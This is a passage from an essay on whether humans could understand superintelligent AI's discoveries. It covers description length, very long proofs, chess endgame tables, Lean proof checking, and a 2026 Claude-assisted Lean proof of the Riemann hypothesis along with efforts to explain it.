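Unlike Turing's universal machine, a brain has limited memory. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that a human mind has finitely many possible states, while other possible minds have far more, so a human could never fully understand them. This may be true if fully understanding something means keeping track of every state it could be in. But physicists understand why the air in a room presses on the walls, though nobody can keep track of every molecule.

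Deutsch himself answers that memory need not be inside the head. He likes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." He grants that some problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve, but he attributes this to limits of speed and memory, which he thinks don't restrict the kinds of thing a mind can think.

A reader can take in only a few lines of a written explanation at a time. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that someone could in principle convert any AI system into a large decision tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. Each line would be clear, like each multiplication in the hand calculation. Writing an explanation down helps more when a person can sum up a page in a phrase and use that phrase in later steps, as a mathematician uses a theorem without going through its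 proof again. Some explanations may be too long for people and impossible to sum up in this way, but we cannot infer from the universality of computers whether any such explanations exist.

### Whether people can acquire any program

An engineer can wipe a computer's memory and load any program, but nobody can do this to people, who may be stuck with the program evolution gave them. Deutsch replies that people only start with an inherited program and can change it.

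Physics students do seem to change their intuitions. Boudry and colleagues describe how a beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics and calculate carefully to get even trivial results. An expert often knows what sort of result to expect before she calculates, and can feel that a conclusion is wrong before she can say why. She develops this sense through a series of imperfect pictures. For example, she may first imagine an atom as a tiny solar system, then learn where that picture fails and replace it with a better one. Repeated calculation can therefore lead to understanding, at least when the calculations are short enough for her to do many of them and notice what they have in common, which the person who spends 6,300 years on one token cannot do.

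This is good evidence that people can acquire ways of thinking that evolution did not give them, but not that they can acquire every possible one. Boudry and his co-authors allow that some theories may one day be too hard for anyone to grasp. They expect human understanding to slow down gradually, and think it implausible that it will stop abruptly.

Patel asked Deutsch about people who struggle with much simpler things, citing a literacy survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans were at the lowest level, where people cannot do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch answered that these people could learn quantum computing. Except in cases of serious brain defects, he thinks such differences come from what people have learned and what they want to learn. He gave the example of relatives who had to migrate and soon spoke languages they had never wanted to speak.

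For the question about humanity, it doesn't much matter who is right about this, because it is enough for some people to understand a discovery. But Deutsch's answer would fit any result. If people learn a machine's theory, he can say they are universal explainers, and if they fail, he can say they lacked the right background or didn't want it enough. Deutsch told Patel that his view that all interesting problems are soluble is philosophical and that no experiment could prove it wrong. But an excuse that covers every failure is easy to vary, which is his own objection to the myth of Persephone. The excuse would be hard to believe if keen, well-prepared students repeatedly failed with many different teachers.

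### Differences of quantity and the division of labour

A large enough difference in quantity may act like a difference in kind. A task that takes 6,300 years is impossible for someone who lives for 80, even if she could do it in principle. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the gap between a superintelligence and the cleverest human could be too large for them to communicate. It predicts a barrier at any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored so high. This is a poor way to locate the barrier, because IQ scores compare people with one another and do not measure how hard a concept is. But Deutsch still needs to account for the fact that no single person could do the hand calculation.

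If a million people divided the operations evenly and passed their results on instantly, each would have 200,000 operations to do, and together they would finish a token in a little over two days. Sharing the work would make the calculation possible, but there might still be nobody who understood the answer.

When scientists divide up a problem, each understands some part of it, but none of the million people doing the calculations understands even her own part. A group can divide an explanation among its members only if each part makes sense to someone, and Deutsch's argument does not guarantee that a machine's explanation could be divided that way.

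### Augmented people

Deutsch's other answer is to improve the person. He told Patel that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand human memory and speed so easily. Engineers might also build a superintelligence decades before surgeons can safely connect anything like it to a brain. Neither point refutes Deutsch's claim, which is about what is possible in principle, but people would have to live through any such delay.

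It is also unclear whether an augmented person still counts as human for the purposes of this question. Someone who uses a notebook certainly does. Someone with an implant that lets her keep fifty ideas in mind at once instead of five very probably does too, provided that she explains the theory, applies it to new cases and finds the mistakes herself. But if surgeons merely connect her to a machine that answers for her, the understanding is still the machine's.

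There is probably no sharp line between these cases. One useful test is whether she can teach the theory to people who have no implant. If she can, they needed only a better teacher, not augmentation. If she and others like her understand it but can never explain it to anyone else, a gap in understanding remains, now between two groups of people.

Deutsch may not mind this, because he uses the word "people" for every being that can think, including AGIs. In that sense, it is true almost by definition that people can understand whatever a superintelligence understands, because the superintelligence is a person. But relying on augmentation is a concession about humans as they are now, because if we need new brain hardware to understand a theory, we cannot understand it with the brains we have.

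### The missing proof

Nobody has proved that people are universal explainers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who examine the insides of neural networks to work out how they produce their answers, have reason to want a proof. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets out a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" and compares it to Deutsch's view. The strong form of the principle is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence in "some explanatory complexity class", and the weak form is that they can understand most of it.

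The paper doesn't argue that either form is true, and it leaves even the definition of an explanatory complexity class to future work. Turing, by comparison, defined his machines exactly and described a universal one. Church's definition of computability looked completely different but picked out the same functions, which is a good sign that both men had found something real. Nobody has an equally exact definition of explaining, so nobody can show that a mind is universal at it. There might also be more than one class, in which case people could be universal within their own class while a superintelligence belonged to a higher one.

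Nobody has disproved Deutsch's view either. He told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". This is a sensible working rule, because researchers who give up on a problem will not solve it, but it could still be false as a claim about minds.

### What the argument rules out

If people had unlimited time and paper, as the argument allows, they could find any result that a machine can compute, if only by running its program by hand, so the mildest degree of the gap would disappear. They could also check any result that can be checked mechanically, as a formal proof can be checked line by line. They could not check a forecast that depends on facts they do not have. They might also still be unable to follow a result as a whole or grasp what it means, because a person can carry out every step of a calculation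 without understanding it. Only Deutsch's separate claim that people are universal explainers would rule that out.

The argument does not rule out any of the four degrees for people with ordinary lifespans. Someone who dies thousands of years before the first token is complete has not found the result and has nothing to follow, check or grasp.

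## Truths whose explanations are too long for a person

People might be able to form every concept a superintelligence uses and still fail to understand some of its discoveries, because the explanations are too long. Nobody could read a proof with a trillion steps, even if each step were as easy as a line of school algebra. A machine with enough memory could, so the gap between people and machines would be one of capacity.

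### Description length

Mathematicians measure how much information an object contains by the length of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. This length is called the object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity. The first million digits of pi have a short description, since a program of a few lines can calculate them. A million digits from rolls of a ten-sided die almost certainly have no description much shorter than a list of the rolls. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program can include a translator from one language to another.

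Most long strings have no short description, and we can prove this by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones. Programs are also strings of zeros and ones, and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ of them are shorter than n − 20 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 2²⁰ (about a million) of the n-bit strings has a description more than 20 bits shorter than itself.

Counting strings does not show that most truths about the world are too long to explain. The count treats all strings alike, and a typical string is like a record of coin tosses, with no pattern to explain. Scientists study things that do have patterns. A list of every eclipse in three thousand years would be long, but orbital theory and a few measured numbers can reproduce nearly all of it. Whether the regularities that matter have short descriptions depends on what the world is like.

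Some cases seem to lie between eclipses and coin tosses. A large language model can predict text it has never seen, so it must have captured real regularities in how people write. Nobody has found a program of a few pages that predicts text as well. Such a program may exist, or it may take billions of numbers to describe those regularities.

A result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin means that it may be impossible to prove that no short program exists. A program could search through all the proofs from a fixed set of axioms until it finds one showing that a particular string cannot be described in a million bits or fewer, and then print that string. But the program would itself be a description of the string, and it is much shorter than a million bits. So if the axioms prove only truths, the program can never find such a proof. For any such axioms, there is a length beyond which neither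 humans nor machines can use them to prove that a particular string has no shorter description. A claim that a regularity is too long for people may be right, and a short description would refute it, but if the claimed length is large enough, no proof of this kind could confirm it.

### Short statements with very long proofs

Mathematicians can prove that some short statements have very long proofs. Take Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and suppose there were a computable function f that limited the length of proofs. Every provable statement of n symbols would have a proof of at most f(n) symbols, where f could grow as fast as you like. Then a program could decide whether any given statement is provable:

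1. Count the statement's symbols and calculate f(n).
2. List every string of up to f(n) symbols.
3. Check each string mechanically to see whether it is a proof of the statement.
4. Answer yes if one of them is, and no otherwise.

The list is finite, so the program would always finish, and it would always be right. But the work of Church and Turing in 1936 implies that no program can decide this for every statement if the axioms are consistent. So for any computable limit, some provable statement has no proof within it. There must be infinitely many such statements, because a higher computable limit would cover any finite number of exceptions.

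The derivation doesn't show that these statements are interesting. It also gives machines no advantage, because many of the proofs would be too long for them too. Harvey Friedman found a fairly natural example about trees, which are diagrams made of branching points. His statement is that for some number n, in any sequence of n trees where the first has at most 11 points, the second at most 12, and so on, one of the trees fits inside a later one. The shortest proof in Peano arithmetic has at least as many symbols as a tower of a thousand 2s, in which each 2 is the exponent of the one below. A tower of five 2s already has 19,729 digits, so no computer will ever store this proof.

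Kurt Gödel found in 1936 that a stronger system can shorten proofs enormously. One example is the proof of the statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex of symbols." (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) If the statement did have such a proof, it would be false, and Peano arithmetic could also prove it false, using the short proof as a counterexample. Peano arithmetic would then contradict itself. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement is true and has no proof that short in Peano arithmetic. Mathematicians still know that it is true, because it has a short proof in a stronger system that allows reasoning about infinite sets of numbers.

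Peano arithmetic can also prove the statement by checking that no shorter string is a proof of it, but this takes more than a googolplex of symbols. Anyone who adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent can use the argument in the previous paragraph instead. Gödel's general result is that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem has a proof of length n in the stronger system but no proof of length f(n) or less in the weaker one.

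This suggests that the length of an explanation depends on the concepts available. A new idea may make an explanation that is too long to read today short enough, as the idea of an infinite set did for the theorem about trees. But a machine might find the new idea first. Its explanation would then be too long for us to read unless we could learn that idea.

If the new idea were an axiom, people would also need a reason to believe it. Most mathematicians readily accept that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since they already rely on it. A machine might treat a much stranger axiom as equally obvious. People could then follow every step of its proofs without knowing whether the theorems were true. One new axiom would not be enough either, because the argument about searching for proofs also applies to the stronger system, which has its own short theorems with enormously long proofs.

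### Chess endgame tables

The rules of chess fit on a few pages. A fairly short program can use them to work out perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. It starts with all the checkmate positions and works backwards. It marks the positions from which a player can give mate at once, then those where every reply allows such a mate, and so on until it can mark no more. Any positions left unmarked are draws. The complete table for seven pieces, which appeared in 2018, covers about 424 trillion positions and takes up 18.4 terabytes.

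Some of the wins in these tables take hundreds of moves. Players used to think that a rook and knight could not generally beat two knights, but in one such position the stronger side can force mate in 262 moves. With seven pieces, the longest win takes 549. Neither side captures anything for long stretches, strong players cannot find a plan to guide their next move, and a grandmaster seems to understand the moves little better than a beginner does.

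ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reports that the physicist Marc Bourzutschky went through the eight-piece endings without pawns and found no win longer than 584 moves, counting until a capture, a promotion or mate. The seven-piece record by that count is 517, and many people had expected the eight-piece record to pass 1,000. So a very large increase in the number of positions has lengthened the hardest wins only a little, at least in the endings he examined.

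People have learned from the tables in easier endings. For more than a century, chess theorists believed that a player with a knight could draw against two bishops by setting up a particular defence, until the tables showed that the bishops generally win. *A Database as a Second* describes how the grandmaster Jan Timman used published computer analysis of this ending to prepare for an adjourned game against Jonathan Speelman at Linares in 1992, which he won. The grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books that use the tables to explain endings.

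The longest wins might have an explanation that nobody has found. The tables give the fastest win, and a slower one might follow a plan that people could grasp. Few players have reason to look for such a plan, since these endings almost never occur in real games. A computer that looks up a move in the tables also doesn't understand chess any better than people do, because it has a correct answer but no explanation, as the Babylonians did with their eclipse table. So the tables show that people can obtain truths they have no explanation for, but they don't show that a machine understands something people can't.

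### Short descriptions that take too long to use

Anyone who knows the rules of chess has, in one sense, a complete description of the tables, because every entry follows from the rules. But that person may still have no idea who is winning. Charles Bennett, a physicist who works on the theory of computation, introduced a measure called logical depth that helps to explain why. An object's logical depth is roughly the computing time that its shortest program, or one almost as short, needs to produce it.

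A string of a million zeros has a short description and little depth, since a short program can print it quickly. A record of a million coin tosses has a long description but also little depth, because the program only has to copy out the tosses. The endgame tables have a short description but appear to be very deep, because every known way of generating them from a short program takes an enormous amount of computing.

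A short description may therefore be useless as an explanation. Even if physicists could write all the fundamental laws on one page, a biologist could not tell from it why a cell divides. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy quotes a similar warning from Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues that Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information something contains, not how hard it is to understand.

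Good explanations are often longer than the shortest description of what they explain. In chess endings with only kings and pawns, players learn a principle called the opposition. If the kings face each other with one empty square between them, the player who has to move must usually give way. The principle follows from the rules, so it adds no information, but it saves a player from working through dozens of possible moves.

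A person needs an explanation short enough to remember and quick enough to use. The rules of chess are short, but working out a 262-move win from them takes far too long. The table gives each move at once, but it is far too long to remember. In simple endings, principles like the opposition meet both needs, but nobody has found such principles for the longest wins. A machine has less need of them, since it can store the whole table or do the whole calculation.

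### Limits on machines

A superintelligence would have limits of its own. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that even a mind with unlimited memory and computing power would have them, as long as it had to obey the laws of physics. Their main example is chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially until they ruin the forecast. Weather simulations are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a guess based on past records for the same place.

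Better measurements add little time to a forecast of a chaotic system. If the error doubled every day, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only ten days, and a million times more precise by twenty. Quantum uncertainty also limits how precise the measurements can be. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable in principle, though they say the question of how much it affects the brain as a whole is partly unsolved.

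A superintelligence could still do better than people with chaotic systems. In the simpler ones, the statistics of the motion are predictable even though the motion itself is not, and a machine might find patterns that scientists have missed. Chaos also limits prediction more than it limits understanding. Meteorologists, for example, understand very well why they cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next month.

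Other processes may be what Stephen Wolfram calls computationally irreducible. Even someone who knows exactly how such a process starts can find out what it will do only by working through its steps. A superintelligence could do this faster than a person, but it could not skip ahead.

Some problems become too large for any machine. If each extra item doubles the time a problem takes, a machine a million times faster can handle only 20 more items in the same time. The chess tables are already close to such a limit. Lichess' *Op1*, an announcement from a free chess website, puts the number of legal eight-piece positions at about 3.8 × 10¹⁶, some 90 times the number with seven. It says full eight-piece tables are not expected soon, and presents a partial one that covers about 1.3 per cent of the positions. A game starts with 32 pieces, but if each extra piece multiplied the positions by 90,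 a million times more storage would allow tables with only about three more pieces.

A machine also cannot recover information that no longer exists. If a language died out and left no writing, recordings or related languages, even a superintelligent machine could not work out what its speakers called the moon.

The explanations that a machine can take in and people cannot are therefore those whose length falls between human capacity and the machine's. That range may be wide. Someone who read ten pages of difficult proof every day for 40 years would finish 146,000 pages. At 2,000 characters a page, 18.4 terabytes of text would fill about 9 billion pages. A thousand such readers who divided the text among them would get through less than 2 per cent of it. But the Peano arithmetic proof of the theorem about trees is far too long even for the machine. A superintelligence that knew the theorem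 would know it much as mathematicians do, through a short proof in a stronger system.

### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy argues that some decisions of a superintelligence will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. His example is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and all the network's weights would be accurate but useless. One that mentioned only the two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

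Yampolskiy also argues that a useful explanation has to be simpler than the whole model while keeping everything relevant to the decision. The counting argument shows that some strings cannot be compressed without losing information. An AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but Yampolskiy objects that these would not always be the best ones.

The mortgage example does not show that people must choose between accuracy and comprehension. The bank could tell an applicant that the network would have approved her loan if her income had been £3,000 higher and nothing else had changed. The bank can check this by running the network again, so the statement can be both completely accurate and easy to understand. Yampolskiy could reply that she still doesn't know why income counts for so much, and that a full answer might have to describe the whole network. Even if he is right, people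 can understand a great deal without a full answer.

The compression argument has the same weakness here as it had with laws of nature. Most strings are incompressible, but a machine's decisions need not resemble most strings. Yampolskiy is right that the best decision will sometimes be impossible to explain to people, but his argument doesn't establish how much they would lose by settling for one they can understand.

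In Mind Matters' *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI*, a shorter version of the paper, Yampolskiy adds an argument from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a program can list leaves some truths about whole numbers unprovable. Yampolskiy matches decisions with mathematical conjectures and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But he admits that his matching need not preserve what the decisions are about, so we could equally well match every decision with a sum such as 2 + 2 = 4 and conclude that they all have explanations.

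Gödel's theorem would give machines no advantage over us, because a truth that cannot be proved from certain axioms is unprovable from them for people and machines alike. The record of a program's calculation is always a proof that the program gave a particular answer. That record may be far too long to read, but its length has nothing to do with incompleteness. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists Yampolskiy's two claims among those without a formal proof and notes that they depend on treating an explanation as a proof.

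Yampolskiy's practical argument is better. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and a machine might hold a trillion, so some of its explanations would in practice be too much for any person. This is very plausible, so there are probably some truths whose explanations a machine could follow but a person couldn't. Whether that matters depends on how many of these truths are important.

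A few short laws explain a great deal in physics, but this is only weak evidence that truths with explanations too long for a person are rare, because scientists could find only the laws that were short enough for them. If half of all important regularities had been too long for people, physics might have gone just as well, and the long ones would have shown up as subjects in which no theory works very well. Human language, economies and living cells look a little like that. We can reasonably expect more of these truths in biology than in fundamental physics, though better concepts might bring many of them within reach.

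A truth whose full explanation is too long for a person may still have a short, approximate one. Suppose a drug works through 400 small effects in the body. A machine can follow them all together, but no team of doctors can. An explanation of the ten largest effects might be enough for doctors to understand why the drug helps most patients, but they might still be unable to predict which patients it would kill.

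## Proofs that are checked but not yet understood

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether Appel and Haken had really proved the four-colour theorem about maps. In their proof, announced in 1976, they listed nearly 1,500 arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if one existed, would contain at least one of them. They then showed that a map containing any of these arrangements could not be the smallest, because some smaller map would also need five colours, so no map needs five. A computer took more than a thousand hours to do this second step.

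In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a person can read through a proof, follow it as a whole and so check it. Nobody could do this with Appel and Haken's proof, so anyone who accepted it was trusting a machine, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that some mathematical knowledge now rested partly on experiment.

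Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that surveyability affects how people check a proof, not whether it is one. This seems right, since people can learn that a theorem is true without learning why. Later work greatly improved the checking of the four-colour theorem. A second team cut the list to 633 arrangements in 1997, and by 2005 Georges Gonthier had written the whole proof in a form that a computer could verify step by step.

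A proof from 2016 is much longer. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that you can colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 red or blue without giving the same colour to all three numbers in any Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². They also showed that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. Their program ruled out every possible colouring up to 7,825, and another program checked the record of its work, which took up about 200 terabytes, around eleven times as much as the seven-piece chess tables.

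A schoolchild can understand the statement of this result. But people could not have found the result unaided, cannot follow its proof, and can check the proof only with programs. Nobody can explain why the limit is 7,825 and not 9,000 except by pointing to the cases, and there may be no better explanation.

### How a proof checker works

Most of the recent cases involve Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, a small part of Lean called the kernel works out the object's type and compares it with the theorem. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and however they came up with it.

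The kernel might have a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs but that programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages. The same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

Even with a perfect kernel, a theorem might not mean what people think it means. If a programmer defined "RiemannHypothesis" as a name for 2 + 2 = 4, Lean would accept a proof of it. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describe this as the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee. People have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but these are usually far shorter than the proof. Reservoir, an index of Lean software, lists a proof of a conjecture about polynomials that has its statement in a separate file of 87 lines. A reader can learn from that file exactly what the proof establishes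 and leave checking the proof to the kernel.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 37,607,912,018 prime numbers below a trillion, and the standard formula for estimating the count is off by only 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function, which encodes the primes. It says that all the points where the function equals zero, apart from some trivial cases, lie on a single line. Thousands of published results assume that it is true.

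On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website. He wrote that he believed he had discovered a proof while working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. His timeline of the work starts on 6 October. He released the proof only as Lean code and did not publish a paper.

The argument builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used to count the solutions of equations in finite number systems. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting a zero of multiplicity ten as ten zeros. So if you can build such a polynomial with a zero of multiplicity ten at every solution, there are at most ten solutions. Ordinary whole numbers have nothing that obviously corresponds to multiplicity, but Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in long chains of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge credits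 Claude with the surprising suggestion that the length of the chain should grow as the square root of the range of numbers under study.

Alpöge says he is presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He has little mastery of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, the symmetrical functions that the later steps depend on. Where Claude was the expert, he paraphrases a summary that Claude wrote, and warns that it "might make zero sense". He intends to learn the argument, lecture on it and write it up properly, and he expects much shorter versions soon. A few days later, Maier (2026) noted in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that nobody, including the proof's author, could explain it from end to end.

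The code had about 17 million lines in 175,000 files, with some 819,000 theorems and lemmas and almost no comments. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, this is seven times the size of Mathlib, the Lean community's library of mathematics. Volunteers who mapped the code found that the final argument took up 6.6 per cent of it. The rest builds the tools for that argument, and much of it is established mathematics that Mathlib did not yet contain.

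So the proof's length is little evidence of its depth. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude also completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 14 million lines long, in eleven days. Andrew Wiles's original proof, including a companion paper with Richard Taylor, fills about 130 journal pages, and number theorists have understood it for decades.

### What the checkers certified

The day after Alpöge's announcement, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through four criteria that a blog post had set out about a week earlier:

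1. The statement is correct. Alpöge used Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had already examined.
2. The library compiles. Dozens of people built it without errors and got the same exported proof file.
3. The code proves the right statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and draws only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
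4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted the exported file, including Lean's own kernel and others that outsiders had written in different programming languages.

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that contained no executable code, so malicious code hidden in the library could not have interfered with them.

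Some of the longest checks were unfinished on the morning of 22 November. Maier notes that Lean's default kernel was still going through the full exported file, although Lean's own checker had already accepted every module of the library. The official comparison tool was also still running, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formal mathematics, had said he was waiting for it. No checker had rejected the proof. The theorems also cover less than some headlines claimed. Alpöge proved the generalised hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions similar to zeta, but not for the wider families that mathematicians often include in the hypothesis.

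Anthropic had an interest in the result. Alpöge works there, Claude is its product, and its shares had begun trading the day before he posted his note. He mentions the timing and rejects the cynical explanation. The people who checked the proof included Andrew Sutherland at MIT and many volunteers, and they used software not made by Anthropic. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything being "fishy" was about zero. He is very probably right, since the kernels would reject a faulty proof whatever its author stood to gain. But their checks don't show how the proof was produced, and the main evidence for how many of the ideas were Claude's is Alpöge's word.

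A second claimed proof appeared within hours, and it has the opposite problem, because its author can explain what each part is supposed to do but nobody knows whether the proof works. Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced the manuscript, which is more than 900 pages long and was written by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who spent twelve years on it without using AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi reports that Masullo himself considers it far from ready.

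### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge mentioned in a footnote to his note that he had produced a written version of the proof for amusement, and that it came to more than 250,000 pages. Many people took the figure seriously. According to the French site Techno-Science, he wrote on the social network X on 23 November that he had been joking about the written version, and apologised. He did not withdraw the proof or the code, though he admitted that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material. His statement that he had not mastered the mathematics did not depend on the page count. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) still repeated the figure as fact in December.

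Two days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions that prove the same theorems. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, not counting comments and blank lines, and is about 230 times shorter than the original. The other has about 300,000 lines and includes explanations and a guide for human readers. An ordinary computer can build the compact version from scratch in an hour or two, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine.

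Volunteers outside the company had already tried deleting code that the final theorems never used, but this removed only about 8 per cent, and the result would not compile. Sernau had more success by replacing every defined term with its definition, which turned the proof into one long, flat argument. He could then cut repetition that had been scattered over many files before packing the argument into definitions again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

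Claude wrote all the code and documentation for both versions, with directions and suggestions from the researchers, according to ITHome's account of the repository's README at the time of release. The README also included a warning that no mathematician had yet read the whole proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, announced the next day that he had finished checking the compact version, but he had used software to do it, so the warning still applied.

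A person could feasibly read the shorter version. At ten seconds a line, eight hours every day, its 76,000 lines would take about 26 days, while the 17.4 million lines of the longer version would take about 16.5 years. Ten seconds is optimistic for a line of research mathematics, but even at five minutes a line, the shorter version would take a little over two years, less than many people spend on a doctorate.

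Someone could read every line of the proof without understanding it, just as someone could do a language model's calculations by hand without understanding its answer. The reader could confirm that line 40,000 follows from earlier lines without knowing what purpose it serves in the proof.

One good test of whether a mathematician understands a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis is to ask her where it fails for the Davenport–Heilbronn function. This function has the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function, but mathematicians have known since the 1930s that some of its zeros lie off the critical line, so any correct proof must contain a step that doesn't work for it. If she understands the proof, she can say roughly where that step is and why it fails, whereas if she has only checked each line, she will have to go through them again to find it.

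Repairing errors is another test of whether someone understands a proof. Granville (2023) describes in *Accepted proofs* how mathematicians have found flaws in proofs and repaired them because the overall plan was robust. Only someone who knows the plan can make that kind of repair. A reader who had only checked the proof line by line could find a gap but would have little idea how to fill it.

### The attempts to explain the proof

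Rubinstein has also written a 15-step outline of the main argument. The Czech site Root.cz describes one of its central ideas as a conflict between how divisible certain objects are and how large they can be. In a simpler case, a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ is either zero or at least 2¹⁰⁰, so if it is also smaller than 2¹⁰⁰, it must be zero. High divisibility seems to serve the same purpose in the proof as multiplicity did for Stepanov.

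Even a non-specialist can follow that much and get some idea of why the proof works. But this explanation leaves out the hard part, which is how to build objects with the right divisibility. The second version of Rubinstein's account is 265 pages long and still incomplete, because several intermediate results lack proofs that researchers can easily follow. Two other attempts to write the whole argument in ordinary mathematical language are far longer, at 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI wrote a significant share of both, and no independent mathematician has fully reviewed either.

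The shortest account is a six-page note that Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted on 2 December. According to MeteoWeb, she starts from a weighted sum over prime numbers, which she samples only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on). She proves that if the average of this sum stays below a particular ceiling, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because a single zero off the line would make the sum swing above that ceiling. Mathematicians can therefore understand from the note how one inequality about primes would settle the question, but they have to go back to the Lean code for a proof of the inequality itself.

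In early December 2026, people did not yet understand the middle of the proof. They had understood the hypothesis since 1859, and some understood the last step and the general idea. The mathematics in between comes from many specialities. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used software to sort the steps of five proofs into 35 fields, and found that this one draws on 12, more than any of the others. He is not a mathematician and the sorting was rough, but Alpöge also describes the proof as drawing on all of number theory. If so, a group of specialists may come to understand the proof long before any one of them does.

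The proof is a clear example of the first two degrees of the gap. Nobody had found one in 167 years, and so far nobody can follow this one. It is only a mild example of the third, since people can't check it by reading but can check it with programs they have good reason to trust. There is no sign of the fourth. According to Vedomosti's *FT*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London calls the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that mathematicians had already built. If she is right, the machine combined human concepts in a way that people had not, rather than using concepts that they cannot form.

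Many mathematicians already treat the hypothesis as proved. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026), a research paper from the same month, cites both Alpöge's release and Sutherland's verification files. The hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, but the institute can't award the prize before the end of 2028. Its rules require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

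The checks alone may not be enough for general acceptance of the proof. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, whom Alpöge thanks in his note, told Quanta Magazine that the question in mathematics is "why?" and that the release "doesn't answer it at all". James Maynard, a Fields medalist, thinks the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it. Neither man seems to doubt that the hypothesis is true. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects both reactions.

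### Three other results from 2026

Six months earlier, people had understood a machine's result very quickly. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that if you place points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample that one of its models had found. Within a week, human researchers had adapted the counterexample's main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

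The researchers did something new with the method, which is good evidence that they understood it. So the counterexample involved only the mildest form of the gap, since people could follow it almost at once even though they had failed to find it for 80 years.

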